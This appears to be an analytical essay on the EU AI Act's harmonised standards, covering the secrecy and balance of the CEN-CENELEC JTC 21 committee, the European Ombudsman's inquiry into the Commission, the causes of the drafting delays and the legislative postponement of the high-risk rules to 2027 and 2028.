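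1. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it.
2. Whoever makes EU law must work openly and give the affected interests a balanced say.
3. JTC 21 publishes neither its experts' affiliations nor its working papers, and a few large companies carry too much weight in it.
4. So the process falls short of what EU law-making requires.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court held that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing such standards on request.

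The European Commission accepts both rulings but says they apply only once a standard has been cited. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, so the public has no special right to see it or the minutes and contributions behind it. By the same reasoning, the Commission must now disclose EN 18286 on request.

The Commission said that there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in disclosing the working papers. This goes further than the Court, which has not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out. The papers' lack of legal effect is not a very good reason to keep them secret, because a bill before parliament has no legal effect either, and people want to read it while they can still change it.

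Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude employees of AI providers. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity that needs people who build AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to the more modest demand to disclose them, since an engineer could name an employer, or a consultant a client, and still take part. On publishing the standards groups' composition and papers, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

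Industry expertise also helps less with the value judgements that Galvagna thinks standards bodies seem to lack the legitimacy to make. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these bodies, notes that they could instead seek consensus among people with opposed interests, but that this may be impossible because methods for detecting and reducing bias are far from settled.

Nobody really disputes that JTC 21's work is secretive. CEN-CENELEC's rules say that working documents should stay within the organisations involved, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else was there or whom they work for without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for participants' affiliations and the minutes of Working Group 2, the Commission's digital directorate answered that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive minutes directly. The platform that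 holds JTC 21's folders lists only the national body that appointed each expert. But five officials in the AI Office can open those folders, and the Commission had said in January 2025 that CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to the platform after each meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the refusal.

CEN and CENELEC say they have told the public more about JTC 21 than usual. The committee has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the ETUC newsletter has about 500 subscribers. Readers can learn from these which drafts are going to ballot, but not who wanted particular clauses weakened.

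The Commission responds to this conclusion mainly by arguing that public authorities control the result. It writes the request, has seven officials observe the drafting, and reviews each standard before citation. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

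These controls should catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are much less useful where the Act permits several approaches. If two ways of measuring bias both satisfy Article 10, and JTC 21 picks the one that is cheaper for providers, a reviewer who compares the text with the law will find nothing wrong. Only someone who knew which alternatives the working group had rejected, and at whose request, could see the problem. The secrecy therefore seems a more serious defect than the balance of seats.

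Some academics would take such choices away from the standards bodies. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal, under which CEN and CENELEC would keep standards that mainly serve interoperability or minimum levels of health and safety. For the AI Act, the Commission would issue common specifications through a more open process. This would answer the objection about legitimacy, but the Commission would still need technical expertise, and much of that is in the same companies.

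### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September by sending the Commission's president a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

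The letter also addressed the Commission's January 2025 statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court said that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty but maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content.

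By the end of April, Anjinho considered that the Commission had clarified several points about its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. She still had questions about transparency, so she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require the standards bodies to be more transparent.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of their standards, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the bodies to open up their procedures, and made several suggestions for doing so. Her office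 announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman cleared the Commission, which was the only party open to investigation because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. The decision does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced, and its suggestions are not binding.

The Commission has some leverage. Its current request, M/613, obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. If the Commission has to replace that request in early 2027, it could also ask for published affiliations. The two bodies could decline the new request, but they would risk losing the work to common specifications.

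A legal duty to disclose whom each expert works for would be firmer, because CEN and CENELEC would have to comply. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for the industry group OpenForum Europe. Its aims include faster standards and more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the Council could add the disclosure duty to the proposal.

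## Why the standards are late and how that helped postpone the Act

JTC 21's secrecy makes it hard to establish why the standards are late, though the dates are much clearer. Outsiders can't see the minutes, so they have to rely on the Commission's decisions, the committee's public updates and what participants choose to say.

### How late

The first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. According to JTC 21's slides for the Council of the European Union, this was the deadline for CEN and CENELEC to adopt the standards, so citation would have come later. Two weeks before the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported in the Euronews article *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the standards had been due by August 2025. CEN-CENELEC told Kroet that "the work will extend into 2026". In June the Commission nonetheless set a deadline of 31 August 2025 in its second request, although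 the standards bodies had already said publicly that they would miss it.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026, which was after the rules for recruitment software and the other uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a summary of Euractiv's reporting published by the digital policy project CADE, gives April 2027 as the date for several of the standards. The table shows how far the targets slipped, dating each one to the end of its period.

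| Measured against | EN 18286, adopted 12 July 2026 | Target of end 2026 | Several standards, end of April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request, 30 April 2025 | 14 months late | 20 months late | 24 months late |
| Second request, 31 August 2025 | 10 months late | 16 months late | 20 months late |
| Original start of the rules, 2 August 2026 | 3 weeks early | 5 months late | 9 months late |

The Commission cited EN 18286 ten weeks after 2 August 2026, when the rules were originally due to start. If they had started then, no harmonised standard would have given providers a presumption of conformity. All the other standards were still under development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

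### What held up the drafts

The Commission sent its first request almost 14 months before the EU published the Act. This is the best-documented cause of the delay because the Commission's own recitals record it. The drafters had nine and a half months between the final text and the first deadline. EN 18286 took nine months to go from the draft its working group agreed on 14 October 2025 to adoption. At that pace, a standard could have met the first deadline only if its working group had agreed on a draft within three weeks of the Act's publication.

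This explains why CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, but not why most of the drafts were still unfinished in late 2025. The early request also gave the drafters a head start, and its ten subjects never changed. The deadline the Commission set was probably a bigger mistake than making the request early.

Those involved say the subject matter is new. The European Commission called it "technically complex and novel" when it reset the deadline, and JTC 21's secretariat told national officials that the standards were the first of their kind. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, says that for parts of the Act there is no state of the art to standardise. If he is right, that would be a serious problem for the drafters, because the Commission had told them to work from accepted good practice.

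The order in which the drafts advanced supports this explanation, although it blames nobody and so suits both the Commission and the secretariat. The quality management draft, which could draw on established management standards, was finished first. The logging draft could follow an international project. The boards' fast track, by contrast, covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Experts still disagree about how to measure bias, so it is unsurprising that these drafts took longer.

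The committee's size and commitment to consensus are also well documented, though nobody has published an estimate of how much delay they caused. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries in the largest committee structure anyone in the field had seen. The secretariat said many of them had never drafted a standard, and it asked the national bodies to support newcomers and submit better comments. In November 2025, ETUC reported that Working Group 2 was still going through "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft, clause by clause.

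Yet the same working group had agreed unanimously on the quality management draft a month earlier, so a large committee can evidently finish a text when its members broadly agree on the substance. Reaching consensus seems to have taken the most time on subjects where members disagreed.

The evidence that experts were short of time is indirect. Smith lists the standards bodies' limited resources among the causes of the delay but gives no figures. On 30 September 2025 the technical boards stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the working groups had dealt with the comments on the requested standards. The boards evidently thought the committee was working on too many projects at once. Working Group 4, for instance, had a draft on the competence of professional AI ethicists out for public enquiry that autumn, although the request does not mention ethicists.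 The same group was responsible for the two trustworthiness drafts, whose new scopes JTC 21 had only just approved.

Those new scopes are also relevant to the Commission's February 2025 review, which had criticised the structure and scope of the drafts. CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays in September 2024, so the review cannot have started the delay. It probably lengthened it, though, because changing what a standard covers usually means rewriting much of it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* adds that some working groups lost momentum while they waited to hear whether paused drafts would become purely European standards or return to ISO and IEC. This is one policy group's account, but it is consistent with the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001.

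Smith also mentions heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. The best-documented one began in October 2025, after both deadlines had passed, so it was more a result of the delay than a cause.

Late standards are common in EU law. Smith's other examples include a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for assessment by a notified body until the EU harmonised the cybersecurity standard EN 18031 in 2025. Given that history, the 23 months the Commission allowed for standards on ten AI subjects look optimistic.

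### The October 2025 package

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures at their meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would send each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry as usual. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry vote, without the second, formal vote.

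The people leading several of the standards objected in a letter that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CMS reported that committee members warned the package could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

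CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the step was exceptional and meant to ensure timely delivery (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say*, 2025). In a longer statement, they said that the boards had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They added that every draft would still go back to its working group and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair had then prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

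The reply is fair about the enquiry, but it overlooks that comments may not change the draft before publication. If the members approve a draft at enquiry and skip the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish it as it stands and save the comments for the next version. The working group, too, can only comment on what the small group has written. A consumer expert who spots a weak bias test in a fast-tracked draft could therefore point it out at both stages without anyone having to fix it before publication. National members could still reject the draft, and the Commission could refuse to cite it, but both remedies apply to the whole draft even if only one clause needs fixing.

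The package has had little visible effect. The only finished standard, on quality management, did not use the shortcut. Enquiry on the draft closed on 22 January 2026, but the members still held a final vote, which ended in June. Seven months after the boards' decision, the catalogue listed no published draft on trustworthiness, datasets or bias.

### The case for postponing the Act

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, also sought a delay, asking in its *Joint Letter* for enforcement to begin at least six months after the standards and other support were in place. According to CADE, some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards existed. Civil society organisations,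 including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), responded to the companies by urging the Commission not to delay.

Taken together, the arguments for postponement rest on four premises:

1. Providers cannot tell how to comply without standards.
2. The standards will not arrive before the rules apply.
3. The cost of complying without them falls hardest on small firms.
4. No substitute for the standards would be better than waiting.

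Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers can develop high-risk systems without them (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). The argument from governments that wanted a freeze, that companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks, is therefore not literally true. But Regnier also said that standards would make compliance much easier. Without one, the hypothetical recruitment company could have tested its software for age bias in August 2026, but it would have had to choose the test and defend its choice.

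Providers of biometric systems had a better case for delay, since they need a notified body to assess their systems while the standards are missing. The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), reported that member states were late in designating such bodies, so a provider might have needed an assessment that nobody was yet authorised to perform. This is a strong reason to delay the rules for biometric systems, but not for recruitment software, which providers assess themselves.

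Companies could also have used the drafts to prepare, but most were still unpublished in May 2026, so a provider who wanted a text to follow would not have got far. CMS sensibly advised its clients to start on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing, so that later changes to the standards would require only small adjustments.

The standards were late, as predicted. This supports postponement only if the extra time gets them finished, and two missed deadlines give reason to doubt that it will. A later date also takes some pressure off the committee.

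Small firms plausibly suffer most, because a firm with ten employees needs much of the same legal advice as one with ten thousand. The Commission said that the compliance burden weighs disproportionately on them, and estimated that its whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. But it did no impact assessment, on the grounds that it had no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. That is hard to accept, since it could have compared a general delay with one for only small firms or only biometric systems. The burden on small firms is a reason to help them, but it does not explain why a large company such as Airbus should get the same extra time.

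The claim that no substitute would be better is the most contested, because the Commission could probably have adopted common specifications. The standards bodies had missed the deadline, and because their new target was the end of 2026, the other conditions in Article 41 were at least arguably met for most subjects. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was "not planning" to develop them and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. CADE describes the planned guidelines as non-binding.

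There are decent reasons for that choice. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, argues that the Commission should use common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. The Commission would also have faced the same unsolved problems as JTC 21, with fewer experts. Common specifications would have been hardest to write for bias and accuracy, where providers needed them most. Quality management would have been the easiest subject, but a standard for it was coming anyway. Still, the Commission could have started on the harder subjects when the second deadline passed, eleven months before the rules were due to apply.

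Even if all four premises held, delay would leave the people the rules protect worse off. Older applicants whom recruitment software ranks unfairly can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law. But until the rules apply, the Act does not require the software's provider to look for the bias, and applicants will rarely find it themselves.

The delay also leaves some systems outside the rules after it ends, because recital 39 of the amending regulation explains that systems already on the market are exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Most software changes often, so many providers will lose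 the exemption sooner, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply only after the Commission had decided that adequate support for compliance was available, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The rules would apply six months after that decision to the uses in Annex III, and twelve months after it to AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Without a decision in time, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

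This tied companies' obligations to the help available for meeting them, which is close to what DIGITAL SME had asked for. But a provider might have learned the starting date only six months ahead. The link would also have created a poor incentive, because companies with experts in JTC 21 could have postponed their own obligations by drafting slowly. There is no evidence that anyone planned to do this.

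Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the two final dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

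The legislators chose the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal and ruled out an earlier start even if the standards come quickly. In return, providers know the dates, and the rules will apply whether or not JTC 21 has finished. The only remaining link between the dates and the standards is a sentence in recital 40, where the European Parliament and Council say that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time. A recital explains a law but does not create a duty by itself, so a provider could not refuse to comply because the Commission had failed to ensure this.

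In recital 2, the legislators blame the heavier than expected compliance burden on the delayed standards and on the delay in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, without ranking the two. Even if JTC 21 had delivered everything in April 2025, the governments' delay would still have been an argument for postponement. In recital 40, the legislators add the late arrival of "common specifications, and alternative guidance". It is odd to present this as something that simply happened, because the Commission is responsible for both and had decided against the common specifications.

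Some critics of the Act were as unhappy with the result as its defenders. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time".

The postponement may be too short. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the late standards at the end of April 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to cite them, providers of Annex III systems will have about four months with the cited texts before the rules apply. DIGITAL SME had asked for at least six months.
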